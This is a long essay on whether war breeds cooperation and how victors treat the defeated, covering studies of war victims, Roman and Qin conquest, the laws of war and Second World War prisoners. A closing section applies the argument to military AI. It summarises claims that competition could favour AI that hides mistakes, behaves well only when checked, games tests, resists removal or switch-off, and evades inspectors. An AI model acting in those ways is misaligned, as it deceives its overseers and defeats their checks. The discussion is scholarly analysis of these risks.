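Some of the disagreement may come from treating all outsiders as one group. In *Exposure to Wartime Trauma Decreases Positive Emotions and Altruism Toward Rival Out-Groups*, Hall and Kahn (2020) compared how 2,479 Sunni Arab refugees from Syria treated their own group, a fairly neutral group and a hostile one. The refugees were most altruistic toward their own group and least toward the hostile one. Those with more exposure to trauma were less altruistic toward the hostile group, but not toward the fairly neutral one. *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* also reports that bias differs from one outside group to another.

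Rivalry would explain why victims in Liberia could welcome refugees, most of whom had presumably done them no harm. It is harder to apply to Syria. In *Violence, Displacement, and Support for Internally Displaced Persons*, Hartman, Morse and Weber (2021) surveyed more than 2,000 people in rebel-held areas. Those exposed to violence hosted more displaced people and looked more favourably on Kurds, but were less willing to host Christians. This is a guess, but hosts may have associated Christians with the government the rebels were fighting.

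In Tajikistan's civil war, neighbours often fought neighbours, and Bauer and colleagues report that people exposed to violence there later trusted an anonymous partner from their own village less. The loss of trust was greatest where the opposing sides lived side by side. Yet the same people joined more local groups, perhaps because they could choose whom they met there. A research review by FREE Policy Briefs (2025) describes something similar in Mali, where people in areas affected by conflict participated more in groups based on kinship and less in organisations open to everyone.

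### Conscripts assigned by lottery

In all these comparisons, victims and non-victims may have differed before the war. The Turkish army provides a much stronger test because it assigns conscripts to bases by lottery. Between 1984 and 2011, about a quarter of an estimated 14 million conscripts went to the south-east, where the army was fighting the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), a separatist guerrilla organisation. The rest served their 15 to 18 months elsewhere.

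In *The impact of armed conflict exposure on altruistic and parochial preferences*, Kibris, Pickard and Uler (2026) studied veterans living in the peaceful west of the country. The researchers gave each man some money and asked how much he would donate to a needy family. For some men the family lived in a mainly Turkish province away from the fighting, and for others in a mainly Kurdish province in the conflict zone.

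Service in the conflict zone had no significant effect on donations to the Turkish family, but it reduced donations to the Kurdish one. Kibris and colleagues conclude that the greater generosity in earlier studies probably came from living in a place at war, where shortages and danger make neighbours depend on each other. The veterans they studied had gone home to places without such pressures. In the pooled analysis, effects were larger in studies that measured violence across a whole community or district than in studies of personal exposure, which gives this explanation some support.

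Their other results complicate that conclusion. Veterans who had seen direct combat gave more to the Turkish family and less to the Kurdish one than other veterans did, so the violence itself may have made some men more generous to their own side. This comparison is less reliable, though, because the lottery assigned men to bases, not to individual firefights. A soldier who has fought guerrillas also differs from a villager whom they attacked. Men who served in the conflict zone were more aggressive and authoritarian and felt more distant from Kurds, but a year or more of army life in a hostile region could produce those effects in soldiers without civilian victims changing in the same way.

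### Who is left to answer the survey

Surveys after a war miss people who died or fled and never returned. Suppose half of a village's 100 adults share food with their neighbours and half do not. If the war kills or drives away 10 of those who share and 30 of those who don't, the proportion who share rises from 50% to 67%, although no one's behaviour has changed. If instead the brave and generous are more likely to die, as Darwin feared, surveys will make war's effect on cooperation look worse than it was.

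Researchers have tried to check whether the people affected by war already differed from others. One Ugandan study began with a list of people from before the war, traced the survivors and allowed for those who had died. Former abductees were more likely to vote and to become community leaders, but no more likely to join social groups. In Georgia, soldiers using artillery and tanks during a week of war had little chance to single out unselfish families, and Bauer and colleagues found that observable traits such as age and family size did not predict who was affected. Attackers may still have chosen victims for reasons that no survey recorded.

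In Ukraine, findings about war and cooperation can depend on how exposure to war is measured. In *Conflict and social capital*, Hoch, Pondorfer and Shkola (2025) found less helpful and cooperative behaviour in places with more recorded war events, but more among people who reported more personal experience of the war. Volunteers may see more of the war because they go out to help, which would explain the second finding even if war had not made them more helpful. Greater exposure on either measure was associated with lower trust in institutions. According to the Stockholm School of Economics' *Does war bring people together or drive them apart?*, other Ukrainian studies suggest that violence deepens divisions, particularly with perceived enemies.

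Most of the pooled studies compare people within one society, so they cannot show what war did to that society as a whole. Victims could cooperate more than their neighbours even if everyone in the country cooperates less than before the war.

### Reaction and selection

If a lottery decided who experienced war, the results could show how war changed people during their lives, but not whether it selected for cooperation. Deaths and departures make that change harder to measure. They are closer to selection, but would matter to evolution only if they favoured a disposition that the survivors passed on.

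Selection could have given people the capacity to become more cooperative after war, as theories of parochial altruism suggest. If so, war should have an effect that other dangers do not, but Bauer and colleagues found that victims of crime became at least as cooperative as victims of war. They cite similar findings after earthquakes and a tsunami. People may need their neighbours more after any disaster, though that does not easily explain why victims still shared in anonymous games years later.

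Another possibility is that danger makes people follow whatever norms their group has. If so, war should also make them attend more rituals or disapprove more strongly of behaviour their neighbours condemn, even behaviour unrelated to fighting. An evolved preference for one's own group would not explain these changes, so researchers could distinguish the two explanations by asking about norms unrelated to helping.

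The Syrian refugees also treated rivals differently from neutral outsiders. This is easier to explain if people can adjust their behaviour to their neighbours than if each person has a fixed type, as in Choi and Bowles's simulation.

The reaction can last long after a war. Across the pooled studies, the effect did not decline with the number of years since the war, though older Israelis' greater readiness to punish unfairness during the 2006 war with Hezbollah was temporary. The survey of 35 countries comes closest to testing whether the reaction passes to the next generation, because it also asked whether war had killed or injured respondents' parents or grandparents. People from families with such experiences took part in more community groups and trusted their central government less. But the survey combined respondents' own experiences with those of their relatives, so it cannot establish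 that parents passed on a habit of cooperation.

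## How victors treated the defeated, and when sparing them paid

The people in these studies decided how much money or shelter to give an outsider, while a victorious army decides whether thousands of outsiders live. Classical Athens suggests that cooperating at home did not make people kinder in general. If it had, cohesive societies should have treated the defeated better than divided ones did. Athenian citizens voted on their own laws and manned their own army and fleet, but when they captured the island of Melos in 416 BCE, they killed the men and sold the women and children as slaves.

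The defeated may still have gained in the long run, if conquest eventually made them members of the group that had conquered them.

### Morris's case for conquest

Morris (2012), in *The Evolution of War*, argues that farming made it possible for victors to rule the defeated instead of driving them off. Foragers who lost a fight could usually move away, but farmers had fields, houses and irrigation channels to lose, and as the land around them filled up they had nowhere to go. Rulers then suppressed fighting among their subjects, partly so that they could fight other states more effectively. Wars between these larger societies were bloodier, but Morris thinks a smaller share of people died violently.

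| | Share of people who died violently, as Morris estimates it |
|---|---|
| Societies without farming | 10–20% |
| Roman, Han and Mauryan empires | 2–5% |
| The same belt of Eurasia, 200–1400 CE | 5–10% |
| The world in the twentieth century | 1–2% |

The last row is the most reliable. Defense One's *War, What Is It Good For?* (2014), a popular version of the argument, compares 100 to 200 million war-related deaths with the roughly 10 billion lives lived during the century. The two middle rows are Morris's guesses, since no reliable statistics survive from those periods. The first row depends on the same disputed evidence as Bowles's estimate of prehistoric war deaths. If killings made up only 2% of deaths before farming, which is one of the lower estimates, the ancient empires did not make people safer.

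The figures count only violent deaths, so they also leave out slavery, including captives who died of exhaustion in mines. And they are averages, which can improve while the defeated suffer terribly. Suppose two peoples of 1,000 each lose 15% of every generation to violence, or 300 people between them. One conquers the other, kills 400 of the losers, and afterwards keeps violent deaths down to 4% of each generation. Once the combined population is back to 2,000, 80 people die violently in each generation instead of 300. Within two generations the conquest has saved more lives than it took, though the 400 people killed got no benefit from it.

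Morris acknowledges that states grew through rape, slaughter, impaling and enslavement. His later book concludes that war made humanity safer and richer but "has done so through mass murder" (quoted in Labaree, 2020, *War! What Is It Good For?*).

Morris also claims that war, or the fear of war, is almost the only thing that has created larger and safer societies. Including fear makes the claim hard to refute. For example, the 27 countries of the European Union formed a common market and a common court without conquest, but Morris could answer that they did so under American military protection.

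Morris accepts that many wars broke societies up instead of enlarging them. He thinks the two kinds of war roughly balanced each other across much of Eurasia from about 200 to 1400 CE, largely because mounted nomads could raid the farming empires. In *Unproductive War II*, Turchin disagrees about the nomads and credits them with driving the growth of empires in the first millennium BCE. The two historians share most of a theory and still disagree about which wars were productive, so the people who lost those wars could hardly have known.

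### Rome's new citizens

Rome fits Morris's argument better than most conquerors. The Italian communities it defeated usually kept their local governments and owed Rome soldiers instead of tribute. Many of these allies rebelled in 91 BCE, partly because Rome had refused them citizenship. Over the next two years, Rome granted it to communities that had stayed loyal or laid down their arms. Rome was bargaining for military service, since it could not easily replace the allied troops. Under the emperors, provincials could earn citizenship with about 25 years in the auxiliary forces, and in 212 CE the emperor Caracalla gave it to nearly all free people in the empire. His father came from Lepcis Magna, a North African city founded by Phoenicians and once controlled by Carthage.

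Citizenship was worth less by then, because courts punished poor citizens more harshly than rich ones. Cassius Dio, a senator at the time, thought Caracalla extended it so that more people would pay the taxes that only citizens owed. Even so, the grant did widen the group, and few ancient empires did anything like it.

Caracalla's grant of citizenship came much too late for most of the people Rome had defeated. In 149 BCE, the Carthaginians handed over hostages and their weapons in the hope of avoiding war. The Roman consuls then ordered them to abandon their city and resettle about ten miles from the sea. The Carthaginians fought for three years instead. When the city fell in 146 BCE, more than 350 years before the grant, the Romans burned it and enslaved the survivors, about 50,000 people according to the historian Appian.

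Roman armies enslaved people on a huge scale. In 167 BCE, after a war in Greece had ended, they plundered 70 towns in Epirus and, according to ancient historians, enslaved 150,000 people. Modern estimates of the enslaved share of Italy's population under Augustus range from about 15% to more than 30%. Slaves formally freed by a citizen usually became citizens too, so slavery brought some of the defeated into the Roman community, but only if their owners chose to free them.

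Qin, the state that later unified China, was at least as well organised as Rome. It registered households, drafted farmers and rewarded individual soldiers with higher rank for the heads they took. In 260 BCE, its general Bai Qi starved an army of the rival state of Zhao into surrender at Changping and then killed the prisoners. The historian Sima Qian, writing more than 150 years later, puts their number at 400,000 and reports that Qin released only the 240 youngest. The total is hard to believe, though archaeologists have found pits of human bones in the area.

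Cohesion gave Athens, Rome and Qin the power to treat the people they defeated however they liked, but there is no sign in these cases that it also made them gentle. Rome was generous where it needed soldiers or taxpayers, and it could be merciless to a city it wanted to destroy.

### Captives in smaller societies

A few famous cases could mislead, so some scholars have compared large numbers of societies. Hobhouse, Wheeler and Ginsberg (1915), in *The Material Culture and Social Institutions of the Simpler Peoples*, grouped several hundred peoples by how they obtained their food, from simple hunting to advanced farming and herding, and compared their customs at each level, including how they made war and whom they enslaved. Slavery was more common among farmers and herders than among the simplest hunters. Farmers had more work for captives to do, so they had a reason to keep them alive even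 if they felt no more sympathy for them than hunters did.

The counts are a rough guide at best. Neighbouring peoples copy each other, so ten peoples with the same custom may amount to a single independent case. The reports came from travellers, missionaries and officials, who varied widely in reliability and often arrived after European trade or slave raiding had changed local warfare. Ranking peoples by how they get food assumes that they all develop through the same stages. Ginsberg answered the study's critics in an introduction to the 1965 reprint.

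In *Captives* (2016), the archaeologist Catherine Cameron reports that raiders in small-scale societies mostly took women and children, often killing their male relatives to do so. Some captives became wives or adopted kin, some became slaves, and many held a position in between. Their captors sometimes adopted their skills and customs. Absorbing the defeated is therefore much older than empires, but a captive could live in a household for years without becoming an equal member of it.

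### What a name for mercy is worth

Even a victor who cares nothing for the defeated may benefit, possibly a great deal, from sparing them, because enemies surrender sooner if they expect to live.

Suppose storming a fort costs the attacker 300 men. If the defenders expect to die anyway, they surrender only 10% of the time, and the attacker loses an average of 270 men per fort. If they have heard that this attacker spares prisoners, they surrender 60% of the time, and the average loss falls to 120. A name for mercy therefore saves 150 men at each fort. In general it saves

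(*q* − *p*)*L*,

where *L* is the number of men lost in an assault, *p* is the chance of surrender without the name and *q* is the chance with it.

Against this, the attacker has to feed and guard prisoners, and some will escape and fight again. These costs can be heavy. Wallace (2012), in *Welcome Guests, or Inescapable Victims?*, mentions that Austria-Hungary spent more on its 1.8 million prisoners during parts of the First World War than it did on explosives. The attacker also has to pay before it benefits, because it earns the name by sparing today's garrison and profits from it at later forts. If keeping today's prisoners costs the equivalent of *k* men, and the defenders of *m* later forts will hear about it, mercy pays when

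*m*(*q* − *p*)*L* > *k*.

If *k* is 200, one later fort is not enough to justify sparing the garrison, but two are.

In 427 BCE, the Athenian assembly voted to kill all the men of Mytilene, a rebellious ally that had surrendered, but reopened the question the next day. In Thucydides' account, a speaker named Diodotus argued for sparing most of them because it served Athens's interests, whatever the rebels deserved. If a city received the same punishment however late it surrendered, he said, every rebel city would hold out to the end, and Athens would pay for a long siege only to win a ruined city that couldn't pay tribute. The assembly narrowly agreed, though Athens still executed the men it held most responsible.

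Julius Caesar used the same incentive in Gaul. He told the Aduatuci, who were defending a walled town in 57 BCE, that he would spare them if they surrendered before his battering ram touched the wall. They surrendered but hid some of their weapons and attacked his camp that night. Caesar sold everyone in the town into slavery, 53,000 people by his account.

Diodotus's opponent, Cleon, argued that rebels have less to lose if they know they will survive defeat. Suppose four towns revolt when they fear massacre, but ten revolt when the besieger has a reputation for mercy. Using the figures above, the besieger would lose an average of 1,080 men in total over four sieges and 1,200 over ten, so terror would lead to slightly fewer losses. Mercy can make people more willing to start fighting, even though it helps to end fighting that has already started.

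Mercy is also a public good within the victorious army. A soldier who takes a prisoner has to escort him to the rear under fire, while the whole army benefits if word spreads that it takes prisoners. Shooting the man may be safer for the soldier but worse for his side, like staying at home in the herd example. An army therefore needs discipline to be merciful. Cooperation inside a group can protect outsiders in this way, but only if the commanders want prisoners.

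### When nobody can answer back

Fear of retaliation is a separate reason for restraint. When both sides hold prisoners, a side that kills its captives endangers its own men in enemy hands. In 1942, Britain and Germany each shackled some of the other's prisoners in a dispute over the treatment of captives. Neither side went further, and they eventually settled the dispute.

Neither concern for reputation nor fear of retaliation reliably protects the defeated. Reputation does not protect people whom the victor can kill in secret or in the last battle of a war, because no later enemy will learn what happened. Fear of retaliation disappears once the loser holds no prisoners and has no army. A victor who wants land without its inhabitants gains little from a surrender that leaves them there.

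In 1940 the Soviet Union shot more than 20,000 Polish officers and other prisoners in what became known as the Katyn massacre. None of the three protections saved them. Poland had no army left that could take Soviet prisoners. The Soviet Union was annexing eastern Poland and wanted to get rid of people who might lead a revolt there. It kept the killings secret and blamed Germany for them until 1990. It did not try to remove the whole population, since a conqueror can kill likely leaders and still want to keep the peasants as workers.

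Settlers sometimes wanted to eliminate the people they defeated. The historian Mohamed Adhikari, who studied clashes between hunter-gatherers and commercial stock farmers, argues that the violence became genocidal partly because the farmers rapidly occupied huge areas of land. They needed it for grazing, and hunter-gatherers who stayed were in the way. In Tasmania's Black War of 1824 to 1831, Aboriginal fighters killed or wounded at least 450 colonists (Clements 2013), but the war nearly wiped out the Aboriginal people of the area. They could retaliate, but they had no way to replace their losses, while the colony could bring in more people from Britain.

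Some killings serve no purpose even for the killers. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009) describes how Japanese officers at Fukuoka beheaded 17 captured American airmen on 15 August 1945, after hearing the emperor announce the surrender. Their colonel later testified that the law under which Japan punished enemy airmen was meant to prevent further air raids. But the war was over, so there were no raids left to deter, and the Americans were about to occupy the country. A court convicted the colonel and 24 other officers of murdering these and other prisoners. Victors and captors may have an interest in encouraging surrender and avoiding retaliation, but angry people do not always act in their own interest.

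### Do the laws of war change anything?

Modern treaties set out in advance how states expect each other to behave in war. No court can enforce these rules during a war, so Morrow, a political scientist, argues that they work only when each side prefers to keep them as long as the other does. The threat of retaliation gives each side a reason to comply.

He tested this in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) and found that each side's conduct matched the other's more closely when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies that had ratified were more likely to comply, but ratification made no difference to how other states behaved. Compliance was lowest on the rules that individual soldiers could most easily break, as one would expect if mercy is a public good within an army.

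Bans on chemical weapons have mostly worked, limits on attacking civilians have mostly failed, and rules on prisoners have a mixed record. Using gas requires special stocks and orders from above, so a government that fears retaliation can prevent its use. Although both countries had joined the treaty that banned gas, Italy used it in 1935 and 1936 against Ethiopia, which could not retaliate in kind.

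Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006) found in *Covenants Without the Sword* that, in wars between states from 1900 to 2003, states that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions deliberately killed no fewer civilians than states that had not. This was true even of democracies and even when both sides had signed. Ethnic and religious differences did not explain the killing either. States killed more civilians in long wars, in wars of attrition, against guerrillas and when they had expansive aims. Downes (2006), in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, similarly attributes the killing of civilians to desperation in drawn-out wars and to plans to annex territory.

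These results are compatible with Morrow's if governments see different benefits in killing civilians and killing prisoners. Valentino and colleagues argue that states kill civilians when they think it will force an early surrender or damage the enemy's war production. Bombing a city might do both. Killing prisoners usually does neither, and it makes enemy soldiers less willing to surrender, so a treaty that adds a little fear of retaliation is more likely to change a government's decision.

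Wallace examined the treatment of prisoners in 79 wars between 1898 and 2003. He rated each captor's abuse as low, medium or high, counting execution, torture, forced labour, starvation and other serious violations. Abuse was worse in wars of attrition and when the captor wanted to annex territory. Captors tended to abuse prisoners less when both sides held them, but this result narrowly missed even a lenient threshold for statistical significance. The effect of shared treaty ratification met that threshold but no stricter one. Cultural difference between the enemies had no clear effect.

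The ratings involve judgement, and Wallace's research assistants agreed with each other only about 70% of the time. He sensibly left out states that never captured anyone, since they had no chance to treat captives well or badly.

Democracies abused prisoners less than autocracies did, which is the best statistical evidence that a society's domestic institutions affect how it treats the defeated. Wallace told Rutgers Today that democracies were half as likely to commit the worst abuse. He attributes this less to kindness than to fear of retaliation, because democratic leaders answer to voters who may have sons in enemy camps. If democracies protect enemy prisoners mainly to protect their own, that would explain why they have treated captured guerrillas and terrorism suspects worse, since those enemies seldom hold many prisoners. Even in wars between states, about a quarter of democracies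 treated prisoners fairly brutally.

### Western and Soviet prisoners in German hands

The starkest comparison is Germany in the Second World War, where one government treated two groups of prisoners very differently at the same time. Chilton gives the figures in *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's later book.

| | Deaths in German captivity | Share of prisoners who died |
|---|---|---|
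| Western soldiers | about 100,000 | 4% |
| Soviet soldiers | over 3,000,000 | 57% |

Other estimates of the Soviet share go as high as two-thirds. According to Chilton, Morrow explains the difference by the treaty on prisoners, which Germany and the Western powers had both ratified. The Soviet Union had not ratified it and gave no sign that it would follow the rules, so Germany and the Soviet Union had no shared expectation of restraint.

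In July 1941 the Soviet government offered, through Sweden, to observe the older Hague rules if Germany did the same, but Germany did not accept. When Admiral Canaris, the head of German military intelligence, objected to the treatment of Soviet prisoners, Field Marshal Keitel replied that his objections came from a chivalrous idea of war and that this war was about destroying an ideology. Germany planned to settle Soviet land and to feed its army and people with food from the conquered areas, and it expected millions of Soviet people to starve. Soldiers who had surrendered had no use in this plan and would consume food that Germany wanted for itself.

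Fear of retaliation was also weak in the east at first, because German leaders expected to win within months. It was strong in the west, where Britain held German prisoners throughout the war. The treatment of Jewish prisoners of war suggests how much this fear mattered. Germany was murdering Jewish civilians all over Europe, yet most Jewish prisoners from the British, American and French armies survived captivity, while many from the Polish and Soviet armies were murdered. Poland had ratified the treaty on prisoners, but after its defeat it could not protect its captured soldiers.

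Germany had an incentive to encourage surrender on the Eastern Front too, but mostly ignored it. In the spring of 1942, Hitler suspended an order to shoot captured Soviet political officers after his commanders complained that it made Soviet troops fight harder. By then, about two million Soviet prisoners had died. Conditions for prisoners improved slightly once Germany needed their labour.

The two fronts differed in so many ways that comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributed. The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905 gives some reason to doubt that culture or type of government was decisive. Russia and Japan were both autocracies and regarded each other as racially alien, yet both treated their prisoners fairly humanely. Japan, which forty years later starved its prisoners and worked them to death, at that time wanted the Western powers to accept it as a civilised state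 and was borrowing money in London and New York to pay for the war.

### Advantage, reciprocity and conscience

Both conscience and military advantage shaped the modern rules, as the Lieber Code shows. Francis Lieber, a law professor in New York whose sons fought on both sides of the American Civil War, drafted it for the Union army, and President Lincoln issued it in April 1863. Lieber wrote that men who fight each other in a public war do not cease to be moral beings, responsible to one another and to God. He also warned that troops known to give no quarter would receive none. The code also let a commander refuse quarter if taking prisoners would make his own survival impossible, and Lieber argued that fighting a war vigorously is best for humanity because "sharp wars are brief". He evidently thought that conscience and military advantage mostly called for the same conduct.

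The Confederacy threatened to enslave or execute captured Black soldiers, and the code called for severe retaliation if it enslaved any of them. In July 1863, Lincoln ordered the army to execute one Confederate prisoner for every Union prisoner killed in violation of the laws of war, and to put one to hard labour for every prisoner enslaved. But when Confederate troops killed Black soldiers who were trying to surrender at Fort Pillow in April 1864, he did not carry out the threatened executions. Strict reciprocity would have required him to kill men who had done nothing wrong. He may have held back for moral reasons, or because he feared that the Confederacy would respond by killing more Union prisoners.

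Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman, campaigned for an international agreement on care for the wounded after seeing thousands of men lie untreated on the battlefield of Solferino in 1859. As *War Unbound* recounts, the first Geneva Convention, in 1864, banned attacks on hospitals, medical staff and their patients. Dunant's motive was moral, but the ban also suited every army that expected to have wounded of its own.

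Later conventions are harder to explain as bargains. The 1929 convention forbade reprisals against prisoners, so a state had to keep treating its captives properly even if the enemy was killing the prisoners it held. States guided only by reciprocity would have had little reason to give up reprisals, which are the main way to enforce a rule when no court can. The 1949 conventions kept the ban and added minimum protections for people captured in civil wars. These provisions are good evidence that moral conviction influenced what states were willing to sign.

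The 1949 Geneva Conventions are weak evidence of how states actually treated prisoners. Wallace found more abuse of prisoners in wars after 1949 than in earlier ones, although those wars may have differed in other ways. Chilton points out that nearly every state has now ratified the conventions, so ratification no longer helps much in telling which states intend to comply.

Schumm, who had commanded US Army Reserve units that guarded prisoners, blames some of the American and British abuse of Muslim prisoners on the habit of treating humane treatment as an exchange (*Reflections from the Social Sciences*). Guards who have learned to treat captives well in return for the same from the enemy have no reason to do so when the enemy holds almost no prisoners, unless they also think cruelty is wrong.

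The end of the Second World War in Europe came close to separating these motives. After May 1945, Germany held no Allied prisoners and had no army left to persuade to surrender. Without reciprocity, the Western Allies treated their German captives worse. They cut rations for many and denied millions the formal status of prisoners of war, and thousands died in overcrowded camps. But the great majority went home alive, although the Allies could have killed them without fear of retaliation. Conscience may explain that, but so may public opinion at home and the Allies' need for a working Germany.

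## What military competition would favour in AI systems

Rome gave its Italian allies citizenship partly because it could not easily replace their troops. Armed forces may eventually be able to replace many soldiers with AI systems, including AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps by taking their own actions. Competition between armed forces would then help shape these systems, and could also change how states treat the people the systems replace.

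### What would compete

Military competition could select among trained models, the weapons they control, the companies that supply the models, military doctrines (rules for how to fight) or whole states. A trained model is a file of numbers, so its owner can copy it exactly.

| | How it varies | How it spreads | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Data, training methods | Copying the file, or training it further | Its owner stops running it |
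| Supplier | Skill, price, what it refuses to sell | Rivals hire its staff and imitate its methods | It loses contracts or goes bankrupt |
| Weapon | Range, price, need for an operator | Purchase, capture, imitation | It fails in trials, or enemies learn to counter it |
| Doctrine | How much officers delegate to machines | Manuals, exercises, watching other countries' wars | Defeat or reform |
| State | Laws, taxes, control of the army | Conquest, or imitation by other states | Conquest or collapse |

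A trait that helps a supplier compete can harm the state that buys from it. A supplier whose system hides its mistakes may win a contract from a more honest rival, and the army that bought the system may then lose a battle because of it. This is a conflict between selection within groups and selection between them, with suppliers competing inside each state and states competing with each other. If a state picks a new system every two years but fights a major war only once every 40 years, its officials choose between suppliers 20 times for every test against a serious enemy. A long peace would therefore favour systems that do well in demonstrations.

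Improvements also pass between competitors. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, point out that companies often recombine features of each other's products, and that AI firms make this easier when they publish their models. They argue that this mixing of lineages weakens selection. A safety feature could spread this way without any supplier or state having to fail.

### The case for expecting selfish AI

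Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that competition between companies and between armed forces will favour selfish AI. He calls an AI selfish if its behaviour helps it spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends this. He thinks that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection and will evolve as living things do, but much faster, because a generation of software can be very short.

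In one of his examples, some companies tell their AI agents not to break the law and others tell theirs not to get caught. Agents told not to get caught can do everything the law-abiding ones can, plus a few profitable illegal things, so they will usually do better and more companies will adopt them. A military equivalent might be a targeting system that avoids hospitals only when somebody is likely to check.

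Hendrycks also expects selection to favour systems that people find hard to remove, for instance because too much daily work depends on them. Tests may not identify harmful systems. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that reduced emissions only during official tests, and he thinks an AI that recognised a test could pass it in the same way.

Hendrycks asks whether the processes that made humans and other animals altruistic could also make AI altruistic towards humans. Animals often help those who will help them in return, but humans may eventually have little to offer. Animals also help their relatives, but AI systems resemble each other far more than they resemble people. Selection between groups, as Darwin described it, could make AI systems help each other, but humans would belong to the successful groups only if they made those groups stronger. Hendrycks allows that very intelligent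 systems might reason their way to morality, but this would protect people only if moral truths exist, those truths are good for humans, and the systems act on them.

He has more hope for incentives, for regulation, and for an artificial conscience, a separate part of the system that blocks harmful actions.

Hendrycks's point about groups assumes that a group of AI systems could do without its human members if they became a burden. In an army, however, the humans own the machines and decide which ones to keep, and his critics base their reply on this.

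### Breeders and buyers

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet the conditions for selection, but deny that selection must make them selfish. They argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding by humans, then draws conclusions that hold only when people aren't doing the selecting. Wild animals have to look after themselves, but people have bred many dogs to be gentle and obedient, and have often killed dogs that attacked them. AI systems are still domesticated in this sense, because people decide which ones to develop, copy and release.

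Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and Boudry and Friederich say that an armed force could select systems for being lethal while keeping full control over which ones it copied. Their theory therefore predicts weapons that obey their owners and are dangerous to everyone else. An army would also want these weapons to work well together, which would make them resemble Choi and Bowles's parochial altruists, except that their hostility would come from orders. Commanders could also ask for restraint if they wanted enemy soldiers to surrender.

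The comparison with breeding is limited because breeders can choose only among traits they notice. Boudry and Friederich themselves quote Darwin's remark that "man can act only on external and visible characters" and mention potato growers who bred for other qualities and ended up with poisonous varieties.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on inspection. Suppose 1% of an army's systems cut corners by attacking targets they have not properly identified. They finish more missions, so the army orders 1.2 copies of them for every copy of a careful system. After 25 rounds of orders, they make up about half the stock. Now suppose inspectors find and scrap a share *d* of the corner-cutters in each round. If *s* is the advantage that cutting corners brings (0.2 here), the corner-cutters decline only when

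*d* > *s*/(1 + *s*),

which means inspectors have to catch more than a sixth of them every time. Boudry and Friederich expect designers to weed out systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit. Hendrycks would expect *d* to fall, because inspectors remove the systems that are easiest to catch and leave the rest to multiply.

Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would deceive its inspectors only if it was already selfish, so deception cannot explain where selfishness came from. They also see no good reason to think selfishness could build up over many generations without designers noticing and responding. The first reply does not cover the corner-cutters, which need no motive. The second is a prediction about inspectors that may hold for a ministry in peacetime but fail when an army needs 10,000 drones by spring.

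Competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Boudry and Friederich give the example of airlines, which attract passengers by being safe and can be ruined by a disaster. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But an airline's customers are themselves at risk, while an army buys weapons to use on others, so this kind of pressure would protect its own soldiers from accidents and do little for civilians on the other side.

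Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about AI systems that "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do. If such systems varied and competed for computing time and money, selection could favour those that seized resources and resisted being switched off. An armed force might have a reason to release software that copies itself. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, reached many computers far from its target. It did not rewrite itself as it spread, so there was little variation for selection to act on. There would be more variation if a worm could improve its own code.

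### Weapons as a means to any goal

AI could also become dangerous without any selection. In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Alexey Turchin (not the historian Peter Turchin) and Denkenberger argue that an AI with any goal covering the whole Earth would acquire the means to defeat its rivals. Even an AI meant to protect everyone would have to deal with people who might switch it off, governments, and other AI systems with different goals.

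They expect several such systems to appear close together. If 1,000 teams were each going to succeed at a random time within the same year, the second would typically succeed about eight hours after the first. They concede that most existing teams are not trying to build anything so general.

In one part of their argument, selection favours cooperation with people. They think a military project working with humans would, in the early stages, have an advantage over civilian projects and over an AI that worked alone. Like reciprocity in Hendrycks's account, this advantage would last only as long as humans had something to contribute.

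The argument depends heavily on the AI having unlimited goals. A system that has to guard a bridge until Thursday has no need to conquer the world. Turchin and Denkenberger answer that an AI without such goals would probably have little effect on world events, but this is doubtful because thousands of weapons with narrow tasks could decide a war.

### Why people cooperate and why machines might

In *Opening salvo fired in coming war with machines*, a 2017 post on the blog Defence-in-Depth, Payne attributes human cooperation to war. He relies on the square law that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. Under this law, if everyone on each side can attack anyone on the other, a group's fighting strength grows with the square of its numbers. A force of 100 that fights an equally skilled force of 50 to the end would therefore destroy it and have about 87 members left. Payne infers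 that war rewarded large groups whose members supported one another, and that people therefore evolved empathy and an instinct to cooperate with their own side.

Lanchester had modern firearms in mind and thought numbers mattered less in ancient hand-to-hand fighting, where only so many men can reach one enemy at a time. His law therefore supports a theory about prehistory less strongly than Payne suggests, although a large group ambushing a small one would still have a large advantage.

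Payne contrasts this history with DeepMind AI agents that gathered apples in a simple computer game and could shoot each other. They were peaceful when apples were plentiful and fought when apples were scarce. He says they cooperated only when it benefited them individually, because they had no bodies to protect and no long history of war between groups. He thinks future AI systems will also face scarce resources and possible conflict, but may respond very differently from people.

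Language models complicate the contrast because they learn from human writing. They could pick up human habits of loyalty and hostility from it without being shaped by the wars that may have produced those habits.

### Copies on the same side

Darwin was puzzled by how bravery could evolve when brave men die in war and cowards in the same tribe survive to have children. An army that runs 10,000 copies of one model avoids this problem because it contains no other type that could benefit from a copy's sacrifice. Nearly all the variation is then between groups, so *F* in Bowles's formula is close to 1, and the largest sacrifice that war could support becomes very large.

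An individual can sacrifice at most all its expected offspring, which is 1 in the formula. In groups of 26 with as little war as the Anbara had, selection would support even that sacrifice once *F* passed about 0.73. With *F* at 0.999, one decisive war in about 4,000 generations would be enough. If the copies are exactly alike, selection inside the group has no differences to act on. Armed forces could then get copies that make sacrifices for each other by choosing a model that works well in large numbers, without needing a history of war. This is an inference from a formula about human genes, which Bowles did not apply to software.

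A copy of an AI model may not even make a sacrifice when an enemy shoots down the drone it is flying, because the model still exists on a server and the army can load it into another drone. The loss is more like a body losing a cell than a soldier's death. Hendrycks mentions bacteria that live in chains, in which about one cell in ten dies to supply the others with nitrogen. The drone may not be an altruist by the definition that applies to Darwin's soldiers, because its destruction need not reduce the number of future copies.

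Copies may still fail to cooperate, however, because they can have different instructions. In the herd example, ten identical agents that each tried to save only their own household's animals could all stay home and end with 0. An agent that expected the other nine to reason as it did would compare 15 with 0 and fight. Telling all ten to protect the whole herd would be more reliable.

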